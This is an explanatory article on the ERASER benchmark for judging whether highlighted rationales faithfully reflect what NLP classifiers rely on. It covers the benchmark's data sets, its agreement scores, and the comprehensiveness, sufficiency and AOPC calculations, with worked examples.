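# The ERASER benchmark and its tests of whether an explanation is faithful to a model

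## What is a rationale, and when is it faithful?

ERASER (Evaluating Rationales And Simple English Reasoning) is a benchmark for language models that give reasons along with their answers. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) assembled seven English data sets in which people had marked the passages that support each answer. They also proposed two scores for judging the passages a model offers as its reasons. The scores are indirect because nobody can look up what a neural network relied on. One measures how far the model's confidence falls when the offered passage is removed from the text, and the other measures how far it falls when everything else is removed.

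### From a film review to a probability

A text classifier assigns a text to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might classify the invented film review "The plot is thin but the acting is superb" as positive or negative. It first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words (here, the nine words). A lookup table turns each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding. An encoder, the main body of the network, converts the embeddings into a new list for every position, called the hidden state, which usually includes information from other words. The hidden state at "thin", for instance, may include some information about "plot". The network then combines the hidden states into a single list for the whole review, and a last layer uses that list to compute one score per class.

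The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Scores of 2.2 for positive and 0 for negative become probabilities of about 0.90 and 0.10. The model's confidence is the probability it gives to the class it predicts, here 0.90.

A rationale is the part of the input offered as the reason for that output. In the review, "superb" is the obvious candidate. *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization* (Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko, 2007) used the word for phrases that people highlight to justify their own judgment of a text. Annotators highlighted the parts of a film review that gave a reason to see the film or avoid it, and the samples they worked from included "the romance was enchanting". One of the three researchers annotated 1,800 reviews, with an average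 of 8.55 highlights per review. A model's rationale also consists of highlighted text, but it has to explain what a network computed.

### Ways of getting a rationale

Some models produce a rationale as part of their design. In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) trained two networks together: a generator that picks words from the text, and an encoder that predicts from those words alone. Training minimises the squared error of the prediction plus two penalties, one for each word selected and one for each switch between selecting and skipping, so that the generator learns to pick a few short phrases. Training uses no human rationales. On beer reviews rated for appearance, the generator kept 14% of the words, and 96.3% of its picks fell in sentences that people had labelled as being about appearance. DeYoung and colleagues count such selections as faithful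 by construction, since the encoder cannot use words it never receives. However, the generator reads the whole text, which matters when judging whether the rationale is faithful.

Many ordinary classifiers combine their hidden states using attention weights. The network computes a weight a_t for each position t, with all the weights adding up to one, and passes on the weighted sum Σ a_t h_t, where h_t is the hidden state at that position. These hidden states already blend several words, so a weight of 0.6 on "superb" may not be that word's share in the decision. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, compared attention weights with gradients (described next) on film reviews. With an encoder that mixes words, the two rankings of the words agreed weakly, at a rank correlation of about 0.37, where 1 means the same order. With an encoder that keeps each word separate, the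 correlation was about 0.65, which suggests that mixing causes a good part of the disagreement.

A gradient is a slope: the rate at which the output changes as one nudges a number in the input. Embeddings consist of numbers, so one can compute the slope of the class probability for each of them and condense the result into one figure per token. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a tiny example of how this fails. Let the output rise from 0 to 1 as the input x goes from 0 to 1, and stay at 1 from there on. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so x gets no credit for an output that depends on nothing else. Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a neutral baseline x′ (for text, embeddings of all zeros), moves in a straight line to the real input x, and averages the slope on the way:

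IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

Here F is the model's output, and α runs from 0 at the baseline x′ to 1 at the input x. In the example, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the average slope is 1/2. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives 1, which is the whole change in the output. In general, the attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness.

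LIME needs no access to the network's internals. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, repeatedly delete random words from the text and record the classifier's output for each version. They then fit a simple linear model to these outputs, counting versions close to the original more heavily, and use the model's word weights as the explanation. Only a limited number of words can have a weight. The nine-word review has only 512 possible versions, but for longer texts LIME has to sample, and the paper's experiments used 15,000 versions per explanation.

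Attention, gradients and LIME all score each token, and researchers usually get a rationale by keeping the highest-scoring tokens. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, notes that researchers have recently adapted such methods to models that generate text. But the methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They argue that every method depends on some assumption about what it means for a word to be absent, or what to compare the input with. Someone with two conflicting highlights of the same review therefore needs a way to tell which is better, and there are two senses in which one could be better.

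### Plausibility and faithfulness

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, "how convincing the interpretation is to humans", from faithfulness, "how accurately it reflects the true reasoning process of the model". An explanation can have either without the other.

Suppose most of the training reviews that mentioned the acting were positive. The classifier could then reach its 0.90 from the word "acting" alone. If it did, highlighting "superb" would be plausible, because readers would accept it as the reason for the prediction, but unfaithful, because the model didn't use that word. Highlighting "acting" would be faithful, even though it would look odd to readers.

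Ribeiro and colleagues found a case where an explanation looked odd but was informative. Their classifier distinguished newsgroup messages about atheism from messages about Christianity with 94% accuracy on held-out data, but LIME's explanations pointed to words such as "Posting", which has nothing to do with either subject. The word came from the message headers. It appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. An explanation method tuned to please readers would have hidden the classifier's reliance on such words. On web pages about the two subjects, which have no such headers, the classifier's accuracy was 57.3%.

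The distinction matters most when someone acts on the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but unfaithful reason for it, and call this possibly the worst case. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) adds the example of American lenders, who must by law state the principal reasons for turning down a loan. If a model made the decision, reasons that merely sound right do not meet this requirement.

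### Why there is no answer key

Plausibility is fairly easy to measure by comparing a rationale with human highlights. The 96.3% for the beer reviews came from such a comparison. The same method cannot measure faithfulness, because a person who marks "superb" is reporting on the review and knows nothing about the network. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that if people understood the model well enough to judge the explanation, they would not need one. They also reject tests of whether explanations help people do a task. A system could highlight random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would soon learn when to trust the model and would do better at their task, even though every highlight was arbitrary.

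If a model is very simple, we can check an explanation against the words the model actually uses. Ribeiro and colleagues trained classifiers that used at most ten words for any one text, so they knew which words each classifier used, and LIME recovered more than 90% of them. This is evidence that LIME is faithful to such models, but people can read those models without LIME, and we can only assume that the result carries over to a large network.

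The dispute over attention shows what happens when there is no answer key to check an explanation against. Jain and Wallace took a negative film review where a model's attention weights focused on "waste", and found a different set of weights that focused on "was" and left the prediction unchanged. They argued that the two words cannot both be responsible. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that these weights had been detached from the network that computes them, and that attention offers one possible explanation among several. They trained whole models to attend differently and did find alternatives, though less extreme ones. A simpler model that processes film reviews word by word had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.700 when guided by the alternative weights, against 0.905 with the original weights. The reply seems right that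 a possible alternative does not prove the original weights play no part in the prediction, but it does not prove them faithful either. Later evidence has mostly gone against raw attention. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) reports that explanations from attention weights alone were notably weaker than the others it tested on a text task.

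Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that researchers should ask how faithful a method is, not whether it is faithful, because every explanation simplifies and a critic can always find somewhere it is wrong. They leave open how to measure degrees of faithfulness. According to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), most work still either defines faithfulness informally or equates it with a specific test, and the usual tests involve deletion.

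### Tests by deletion

These tests treat a highlight as a claim that can be checked. If "superb" drives the prediction, deleting it should lower the model's confidence. Jacovi and Goldberg call this a stress test and point out that it assumes the parts of an input contribute independently. If the review said "superb" twice, deleting either one might change nothing, and the test would wrongly count both as unimportant.

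Zaidan and colleagues had used the idea in 2007 for a different purpose, to train a better classifier. They made contrast examples by copying each review with one human rationale deleted, and required the classifier to be more confident about the original than about each copy by a set margin. With 1,600 training reviews, accuracy rose from 88.5% to 92.2%. They also trained ordinary classifiers on altered reviews. Removing the rationales lowered accuracy, and keeping only the rationales lowered it more, so the rationales held much of the evidence but not all of it. Their classifier used only which words were present, so gaps in the sentences caused no problems. They expected systems that parse grammar to behave strangely on such text, and suggested replacing each deleted word with a special mask token.

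In image recognition, deletion became a way to grade explanations. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, started from heatmaps, which give every region of an image a number for its importance. They overwrote the most important 9×9-pixel patch with random values, then the next, up to 100 patches or 15.7% of the image, and followed the classifier's score f as it fell. A good heatmap puts the patches that matter first, so the curve drops early. The area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC, sums this up:

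AOPC = 1/(L + 1) × Σ [f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)], for k from 0 to L

where x⁽⁰⁾ is the intact image, x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k patches, and L is the number of patches; the result is then averaged over all images. For comparison they also removed patches in random order. This random baseline proved its worth, since on one of the three image collections the heatmaps made from plain gradients did worse than chance. Nobody had to say what a good heatmap looks like. On the other hand, as Sundararajan and colleagues objected, a score may fall simply because the network has never seen an image with patches of noise in it.

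ERASER's use of the terms comprehensiveness and sufficiency goes back to work on models that first select a rationale and then predict from it. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) describes how such a model can select a rationale that is short and enough to predict from but explains nothing. The generator, which selects the words, processes the whole text and may already have determined the answer. It could then pass on only the first word of every positive review and only the last word of every negative one. The second network would receive "The" from the review above and correctly answer "positive". Something similar happened in practice. On a beer review that complained of "swamp water", one model's rationale was ". looks", "no" and "no".

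Sufficiency requires that the rationale alone predict the label as well as the full text does, which doesn't rule this out. The paper therefore adds comprehensiveness, which requires the leftover words to be clearly less informative about the label than the rationale is. A third network is trained to predict the label from the leftover words, and the generator is trained to make those predictions fail. If the generator selects "The" and leaves out "superb", the third network can still predict the label, and training penalizes the generator. On the beer review, the full model selected "cloudy" and "pretty gross", among other phrases.

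DeYoung and colleagues took the two conditions from there and the contrast examples from Zaidan and colleagues, and turned them into measurements on a model that is already trained. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the model's confidence when the rationale is removed, and sufficiency is the fall when only the rationale is kept. The earlier conditions concern how well a network trained to read the words can predict the correct label from them, whereas the ERASER scores measure how one particular model's confidence changes, whether its prediction is right or wrong. Shanklin and colleagues prove that the two scores can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders. DeYoung and colleagues offered the scores as a starting point and called the best way to measure faithfulness an open question.

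## What does the ERASER benchmark contain?

Seven researchers at Northeastern University and the software company Salesforce built ERASER, released it in 2019 and presented it at the ACL conference in July 2020. Earlier work on explanations had used different data and different measures, which made it hard to compare methods. DeYoung and colleagues modelled ERASER on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks that they believed had driven rapid progress by giving researchers common tests. They planned a similar leaderboard but preferred to call it a "results board" because they did not want any single score to decide which model is best. They also published the test answers, partly because they did not consider the choice of scores settled.

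### The seven data sets

ERASER contains seven classification data sets from earlier work, all converted to one format. Each example has an input text, a label, and the rationale that people marked for that label.

| Data set | Task | Examples (approx.) | Average length (tokens) | Share marked as rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | Does a clinical trial report that a treatment significantly raised, lowered or did not change an outcome? | 9,900 | 4,761 | 1.3% |
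| BoolQ | Answer a yes/no question from a Wikipedia article | 10,700 | 3,583 | 6.6% |
| Movie Reviews | Is the review positive or negative? | 2,000 | 774 | 9.4% |
| FEVER | Does the text support or refute a claim? | 110,000 | 327 | 20.0% |
| MultiRC | Is a proposed answer to a question about a passage true or false? | 32,000 | 303 | 17.4% |
| CoS-E | Choose one of five answers to a commonsense question | 10,900 | 28 | 26.6% |
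| e-SNLI | Does one sentence follow from another, contradict it, or neither? | 569,000 | 16 | 27.3% |

The shares are for the training data, and the length for e-SNLI is for one of the two sentences in each example. A typical rationale in Evidence Inference is a passage of about 39 tokens in an article of nearly 4,800, whereas in e-SNLI it's a word or two.

Some of the conversions changed the task. DeYoung and colleagues dropped the FEVER claims that the text neither supports nor refutes. The original BoolQ data set had not kept the source articles, so they searched an archived copy of Wikipedia for the source paragraphs and discarded questions without a close match. ERASER also leaves out the explanations that people wrote in their own words for CoS-E and e-SNLI.

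In e-SNLI, annotators had to mark at least one word in the first sentence of a pair if the second followed from it, and at least one word in each if the two contradicted each other. If neither was the case, they could mark words only in the second sentence. So an example with no highlight in the first sentence must have the label "neither", whatever the highlighted words are.

### Enough evidence, or all of it

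DeYoung and colleagues call a human rationale sufficient if it is enough to justify the answer and comprehensive if it includes all the evidence. If a film review praises both the acting and the script, the praise for the acting is sufficient to justify the label "positive", but a comprehensive rationale also includes the praise for the script. The two faithfulness scores have similar names, but they measure a model's confidence, not what people marked.

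The difference matters when comparing a model's highlights with human ones. A model that highlights the comments on the script would look wrong if the annotator had stopped after marking those on the acting. DeYoung and colleagues considered the rationales in FEVER, MultiRC, CoS-E and e-SNLI already more or less complete. For the other three data sets, they hired people to mark all the evidence in every Movie Reviews test review and in part of the test data for Evidence Inference and BoolQ.

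Two fluent English speakers were paid $8.50 an hour to mark the 200 film reviews, which took about five minutes each. Four medical professionals marked 125 articles for Evidence Inference. They were paid an average of $13 per article and took an average of 31 minutes. For BoolQ, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, marked 199 documents, with three workers per document. Each job paid $1.50 and took 21 minutes on average, which works out to about $4.30 an hour. The researchers wrote that they had not expected it to take so long and had not intended to pay so little.

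The complete rationales are much longer than the original highlights. In the validation data for Movie Reviews, the original highlights cover 7.5% of the text, while the complete rationales cover 19.1% in a set of 50 exhaustively marked reviews. For Evidence Inference, the figures are 1.4% and 4.5%.

To check whether annotators agree, DeYoung and colleagues used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. Two people who each mark a random tenth of the words will agree on 82% of them, mostly because both leave the same words unmarked. Kappa is

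κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed share of agreement and pₑ the share expected by chance. It is 0 for the two random markers and 1 for perfect agreement. The values were 0.85 for FEVER, 0.74 for e-SNLI, 0.73 for MultiRC, 0.71 for Movie Reviews, and 0.62 for both CoS-E and BoolQ. Evidence Inference has no value, because only one professional read each article.

DeYoung and colleagues describe this as substantial agreement or better, but the figures are probably somewhat generous because, for Movie Reviews, BoolQ and e-SNLI, they compared each annotator with a majority vote that included the annotator's own. Movie Reviews had two annotators, so a majority required both, and on average only 69% of the words one annotator marked as evidence were also marked by the other. The high value for FEVER comes from only 24 documents.

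### Scoring agreement with people

ERASER has three scores for plausibility. In the earlier review, "The plot is thin but the acting is superb", a person might mark "the acting is superb".

Intersection-over-union (IOU) is the number of tokens that two highlights share, divided by the number that either contains. If a human highlights "the acting is superb" and a model highlights "but the acting is", the highlights share three words and together cover five, so the IOU is 3/5 = 0.6. ERASER counts an IOU above 0.5 as a match. It then computes an F1 score from the matches, which balances precision (the share of the model's highlights that match a human one) against recall (the share of human highlights that the model found). This model would have an F1 score of 1. A model that highlighted only "superb" would have an IOU of 1/4 and an F1 score of 0.

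Token F1 counts single words and has no threshold. For "but the acting is", three of the model's four words match three of the person's four, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.75. For "superb", precision is 1 and recall is 1/4, so F1 is 0.4. Both scores are higher for the highlight that leaves out the most telling word, because they count all marked words equally.

For attribution methods, which score every token, ERASER uses the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). The curve shows precision and recall at each step down the ranking, starting from the highest-scoring token. The area is 1 if all the words that people marked come first. The AUPRC of a random ranking varies so much between data sets that a method's AUPRC means little without it for comparison. On CoS-E, for example, attention weights scored 0.606 and random numbers scored 0.594.

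### Models that select and then predict

DeYoung and colleagues tested several models that first select part of the text and then predict from that part alone. They reimplemented Lei and colleagues' model and, in one version, also trained its selecting network on the human rationales. Their "BERT-to-BERT" pipeline uses two copies of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. One copy learns from human rationales which sentences to select, and the other learns to predict the label from those sentences. The table gives the results for both models when trained with human rationales. The task score is accuracy for CoS-E and F1 for the other datasets.

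| Data set | BERT-to-BERT: task | IOU F1 | Token F1 | Lei and colleagues: task | IOU F1 | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | 0.708 | 0.455 | 0.468 | 0.461 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| BoolQ | 0.544 | 0.052 | 0.134 | 0.381 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Movie Reviews | 0.860 | 0.075 | 0.145 | 0.914 | 0.124 | 0.285 |
| FEVER | 0.877 | 0.835 | 0.812 | 0.719 | 0.218 | 0.234 |
| MultiRC | 0.633 | 0.416 | 0.412 | 0.655 | 0.271 | 0.456 |
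| CoS-E | 0.344 | 0.389 | 0.519 | 0.477 | 0.255 | 0.331 |
| e-SNLI | 0.733 | 0.704 | 0.701 | 0.917 | 0.693 | 0.692 |

BERT-to-BERT's rationales match human rationales closely on FEVER and hardly at all on BoolQ. The size of the human rationales seems to matter more than document length. Document length cannot fully explain the gap, because the articles in Evidence Inference are longer than BoolQ's and BERT-to-BERT does much better there. BERT-to-BERT selects whole sentences, and a typical human rationale in FEVER and Evidence Inference is about one sentence long. In BoolQ it is a paragraph of about 110 tokens, so a single correct sentence covers perhaps a fifth of it, too little to count as a match. In Movie Reviews people marked short phrases, so a whole sentence is too much. DeYoung and colleagues concluded that no existing model could adapt to such different lengths.

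Models could predict well without selecting the same evidence as people. Lei and colleagues' model scored 0.920 for prediction on Movie Reviews when trained without human rationales, slightly higher than when trained with them, but its IOU F1, which measures overlap with human rationales, was 0.012.

### Are these models faithful by construction?

DeYoung and colleagues did not report comprehensiveness or sufficiency for these models. They regarded the models as "inherently faithful" because the predictor sees only the selected text, and they assumed that the two networks are independent.

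Jain and Wallace, who both co-wrote the ERASER paper, developed a method called FRESH with Wiegreffe and Pinter, their opponents in the dispute over attention. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020) describes the method. A first classifier reads the full text, and an attribution method scores its tokens. An extractor keeps the highest-scoring tokens, and a new classifier learns to predict from these extracts alone. The attribution scores need not be faithful to the first classifier, because the extracts are used to explain only the new one. On Movie Reviews, the new classifier reached an F1 of 0.94 with 30% of each text, compared with 0.95 for a model that read everything. But Jain and colleagues acknowledged that the method cannot explain why the extractor chose a particular extract.

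Most later objections concern that choice. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* had already warned that a selector can signal its prediction through an uninformative word. In *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021) argue that the earlier paper's remedy of requiring comprehensive rationales does not prevent this. The selector can pass on all the real evidence along with the signal, and the predictor can ignore the evidence. The rationale would then look more reasonable without explaining the prediction any better.

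Training can even favour such codes. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) proves that if the input fully determines the label and has at least as many features as there are classes, the selector can convey the class through its choice of a single feature. When training penalizes longer selections, the best solution selects at most one feature.

A model could cheat in this way, but these arguments don't establish whether trained models do. To look for evidence, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, trained a separate classifier to guess the model's decision from only the positions of the selected words. For film reviews, where chance is 50%, it was right 69% of the time with the model of Lei and colleagues and 54% with FRESH. For news articles on four topics, where chance is 25%, the figures were 41% and 35%. Jacovi and Goldberg note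 that this does not prove the predictor uses the positions. Highlights could also differ in position without any cheating, for instance if unhappy reviewers tend to give their verdict earlier. The lower figures for FRESH suggest that training the networks separately helps. On e-SNLI, though, a selector trained on human highlights could pick up such a signal from the marking rules.

A rationale can also mislead without containing a code. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a review of a film about the history of Iran, in which the reviewer is disappointed that the film was so short. The selector has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews and judges the review negative for that reason, but it passes on "disappointed", the sort of word that human annotators mark. The predictor does use "disappointed", but the model would have called the review positive if the film had been about Hawaii.

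Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) found in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* that selection can create false patterns even in clean data. They trained a selector to pick a random 10% of each beer review, and a predictor trained on these selections reached about 95% accuracy. A predictor trained on full reviews reached only about 58% on the same selections, so they contained little real evidence. The first predictor's accuracy did not carry over to new reviews, so it had mostly learned accidental patterns in the selections. When the selector and predictor train together, they can reinforce such patterns. In one example, which Liu and colleagues say they cherry-picked, the entire rationale for a positive review was a full stop.

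Zheng and colleagues also tested how stable the selections are by replacing single words in film-review sentences with near-synonyms, such as "story" with "narrative". Among cases where the prediction stayed the same, the selected words changed in 34% for one model and 23% for another. Graduate students who had seen ten of a model's selections then tried to match selections to sentences. They got 45 of 80 right, compared with about 40 expected from guessing. This is evidence that people cannot anticipate the selector, but it does not show whether the predictor used the selected words.

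"Faithful by construction" is therefore true only of the predictor, not of the whole model. Despite the objections, *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) still describes the basic design as faithful, though it notes that the design produces poor rationales when built on pretrained models.

### Later data sets and toolkits

DeYoung and colleagues hoped for rationales in other languages, and later researchers collected some, particularly for hate speech. *HateXplain* (2020) contains about 20,000 English posts from Twitter and Gab, with highlights from three annotators. According to *Why Is It Hate Speech?* (2022), its evaluation follows ERASER for both plausibility and faithfulness. *X-MuTeST* (2026) adds word-level rationales in Hindi and Telugu as well as English. Annotators agree less about hate speech. *Disagreeing Rationales*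 (2026) reports agreement of 0.49 on HateXplain's highlights, where 1 is perfect, and 0.62 on a similar collection of Brazilian Instagram comments. A plausibility score on such data therefore depends a good deal on whose highlights one uses.

Toolkits have also adopted the scores. *ferret* (2022), a Python library for comparing attribution methods, includes faithfulness and plausibility scores, and its code cites ERASER for all three agreement measures. However, ferret reports the plain IOU for each text without applying the 0.5 threshold. In the example above, "but the acting is" would get 0.6 and "superb" 0.25, instead of 1 and 0, so ferret's IOU figures are not comparable with those in the ERASER paper. *EvalxNLP* (2025), a newer toolkit, replaces the two faithfulness scores with "soft" versions because its developers considered complete removal of tokens inaccurate. The original pair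 is still used, for example in *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (October 2026).

The Movie Reviews dataset is also available outside ERASER's own site, on Hugging Face as *movie_rationales* and in TensorFlow's catalogue. Recent changes to the Hugging Face copy have been routine maintenance, such as deleting an old metadata file. Seminar slides from TU Wien (2022) mention a leaderboard and link to the ERASER site, but it is unclear whether anyone still maintains the leaderboard or the site.

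## How are comprehensiveness and sufficiency calculated?

Both scores compare the output of a trained model on a full text with its output on an altered copy. DeYoung and colleagues write m(x)ⱼ for the probability that model m gives to class j on input x, where j is the class the model predicts on the full text. With r for the rationale and x \ r for the text without it, the scores are

comprehensiveness = m(x)ⱼ − m(x \ r)ⱼ

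sufficiency = m(x)ⱼ − m(r)ⱼ

In the review "The plot is thin but the acting is superb", the rationale might be "superb". Suppose the classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.90 on the full review, 0.40 on "The plot is thin but the acting is", and 0.85 on "superb" alone. Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50, and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05. Both are good results, because higher comprehensiveness and lower sufficiency are better. Despite its name, the sufficiency score measures how far the rationale falls short of being sufficient.

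The class j stays the same even if the model would choose another class for the altered text, and j doesn't have to be correct. The scores also don't depend on whether the decision changes. A fall from 0.99 to 0.51 counts as 0.48, although a two-class model still gives the same answer. A fall from 0.52 to 0.48 counts as only 0.04, even though it reverses the answer. Some systems don't produce graded confidence. Reichel (2022), in *Measuring explainability in hate speech detection using the HateXplain dataset*, applied ERASER to a classifier made of rules that either match a sentence or don't. The scores for a single sentence were therefore 0 or 1, and only the average over many sentences could be in between.

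ERASER's scoring script does not run the model. Users supply a file with the model's probabilities for the full text, the text without the rationale and the rationale alone, and the script subtracts them. Users therefore decide how to remove a word. Reichel listed three options for the rule-based classifier: replacing the word with a marker for unknown words, deleting it and parsing the sentence again, or masking it in the existing parse.

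### Negative values

Either score can be negative, because a model can become more confident when part of the text is missing. If the full review gets 0.90, each score can range from −0.10, if the altered text gets 1.00, to 0.90, if it gets 0.

Suppose an explanation highlights "thin", and deleting that word raises the probability of "positive" from 0.90 to 0.97. Comprehensiveness is then −0.07. DeYoung and colleagues call such a result counter-intuitive if the rationale really was the reason for the prediction. Here "thin" did influence the model, but it lowered the probability of "positive". The score counts only evidence for the predicted class, so an explanation that highlights every word that influenced the model can score worse than one that highlights only the favourable words.

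Negative sufficiency is less surprising. If the rationale is "the acting is superb", keeping only those words removes the complaint about the plot, and the probability of "positive" might rise from 0.90 to 0.95, giving a sufficiency of −0.05. It is less clear whether −0.05 is better than 0. It is better under the rule that lower is better, but the code of the ferret library lists 0 as the best value for sufficiency while allowing values down to −1. If the aim is to reproduce the model's original confidence, 0 is the natural target, and a clearly negative value means that the rationale is one-sided or that the model behaves oddly when given fragments of text.

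### High and low scores in combination

A rationale can do well on one score and badly on the other. The table gives an example of each combination, with invented probabilities of "positive".

| Text | Rationale | Full text | Without rationale | Rationale alone | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The plot is thin but the acting is superb | superb | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
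| Superb acting and a superb script | the first "superb" | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| The acting is not bad | not | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| The plot is thin but the acting is superb | the first "The" | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.38 |

In the first row, the model's prediction depends on "superb" and changes little when that is the only word kept. In the second, the evidence appears twice, so comprehensiveness is low even though the model may well have used the highlighted word. The low score is fair if the rationale is meant to include all the evidence, and highlighting both words would raise it.

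The third row shows evidence that works only in combination. Removing "not" makes the review call the acting bad, so the comprehensiveness score is high. The sufficiency score is also high, because "not" means almost nothing on its own. The highlight is again incomplete, and "not bad" would get a better (lower) sufficiency score.

In the last row, the word is neither needed nor enough, which usually means that the explanation picked the wrong word. But the same pattern can appear without any mistake in the explanation when a model adds up weak hints from many words, because no short rationale can capture much of the evidence. *Normalized AOPC* (2024) shows that both scores get worse as a model relies on more features, and that interactions between features also change the best comprehensiveness score any explanation could reach.

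A simplified model gives exact scores for the middle two cases. Suppose the input contains two particular words, and the model outputs 1 if at least one of them is present and 0 otherwise. A rationale with just one of the words then scores 0 on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency. If the model instead outputs 1 only when both words are present, the same rationale scores 1 on both measures. Under either rule, a rationale with both words gets the ideal scores of 1 for comprehensiveness and 0 for sufficiency.

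If words never interacted in this way, there would be no need for two scores. Suppose each word added a fixed amount to the probability, whatever the other words were. Deleting the rationale would remove its own share, and keeping only the rationale would remove everyone else's, so that

comprehensiveness + sufficiency = m(x)ⱼ − m(∅)ⱼ

where m(∅)ⱼ is the probability for an empty text. The right-hand side does not depend on the rationale, so any gain in comprehensiveness would bring an equal improvement in sufficiency. When the sum is smaller than the right-hand side, the rationale and the rest of the text duplicate each other. When it is larger, they work jointly. If the empty text gets 0.50 in the running example, the right-hand side is 0.40, but the two scores add up to 0.55. The word "superb" adds 0.35 to an empty text and 0.50 to the rest of the review, perhaps because there it has to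 outweigh "thin".

### From importance numbers to a rationale

The formulas require a specific set of words, so DeYoung and colleagues convert the scores from attention, gradients or LIME into a rationale by keeping the k tokens with the highest scores. If a method gives "superb" 0.41, "acting" 0.12 and every other word a lower score, then k = 2 produces the rationale "acting superb". The selected words don't have to be adjacent.

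ERASER sets k, the number of tokens to remove, separately for each data set, to the average length of the human rationales. In Movie Reviews, people marked 9.4% of reviews that average 774 tokens, so k would be about 73. A single highlighted phrase averages only 7.7 tokens, so taking "rationale length" to mean one phrase would make k about a tenth as large. Because k is the same for every review in the data set, it amounts to more than a third of a 200-token review but less than 4% of a 2,000-token one.

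This method is fast because the model has to process only three versions of each text. Deleting one token at a time from a 774-token review takes 775 runs. DeYoung and colleagues acknowledged that the threshold was "rather ad-hoc" and that another k could give quite different results. Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, add that k is hard to choose for data without human rationales, and that scores from data sets with different k are not comparable.

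The rationale can also depend on whether words are ranked by signed value or absolute size. Some methods give negative numbers to words that count against the predicted class. If "thin" gets −0.18, it comes last in a signed ranking but second, ahead of "acting", in an absolute one. With k = 2, the absolute ranking gives the rationale "thin superb", and deleting it removes evidence both for and against the predicted class. ferret has an option to select only tokens with positive values. EvalxNLP's *Evaluation Metrics* describes a similar rule for comparing a model's highlights with human ones, which takes as many tokens as the average human rationale contains but counts only those with a positive influence.

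### Averaging over several cut-offs

To depend less on a single k, DeYoung and colleagues also calculate the scores at five cut-offs: the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. They call the average AOPC, the area over the perturbation curve, after the measure that Samek and colleagues used for images. For comprehensiveness, the printed formula is

AOPC = 1/(B + 1) × Σ [m(x)ⱼ − m(x \ rₖ)ⱼ], for k from 0 to B

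where B is the number of cut-offs, here 5, and rₖ contains all the tokens up to the k-th cut-off. For sufficiency, m(rₖ)ⱼ takes the place of m(x \ rₖ)ⱼ. With both scores at all five cut-offs, the model has to process 11 versions of each text.

Suppose a review has 100 tokens and the model's confidence is 0.90.

| Top-ranked tokens removed | Confidence | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
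| 10 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

The falls add up to 1.60, so their average is 1.60/5 = 0.32. The printed formula averages six terms instead of five, because its sum starts at k = 0, where nothing has been removed and the fall is zero. This gives 1.60/6, or about 0.27. The extra zero lowers every score by a sixth when there are five cut-offs, but it hardly mattered in Samek and colleagues' version, which had up to 100 steps.

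Later users have mostly left the zero out. Zaman and Belinkov describe AOPC as the average over the five groups, and ferret's code takes a plain mean of the falls. Including the zero multiplies every score by 5/6, so the choice doesn't affect how methods rank. It matters when comparing a new result with a published one, because a score of 0.32 without the zero is about 0.27 with it.

AOPC averages the values at five unevenly spaced cut-offs and counts them equally, so it is not really an area, despite its name. Three of the five values come from the first 10% of the tokens, which gives the top of the ranking much more weight than it would have in a true area. In the example, joining the points with straight lines and averaging the height of the curve from 0% to 50% would instead give 0.44.

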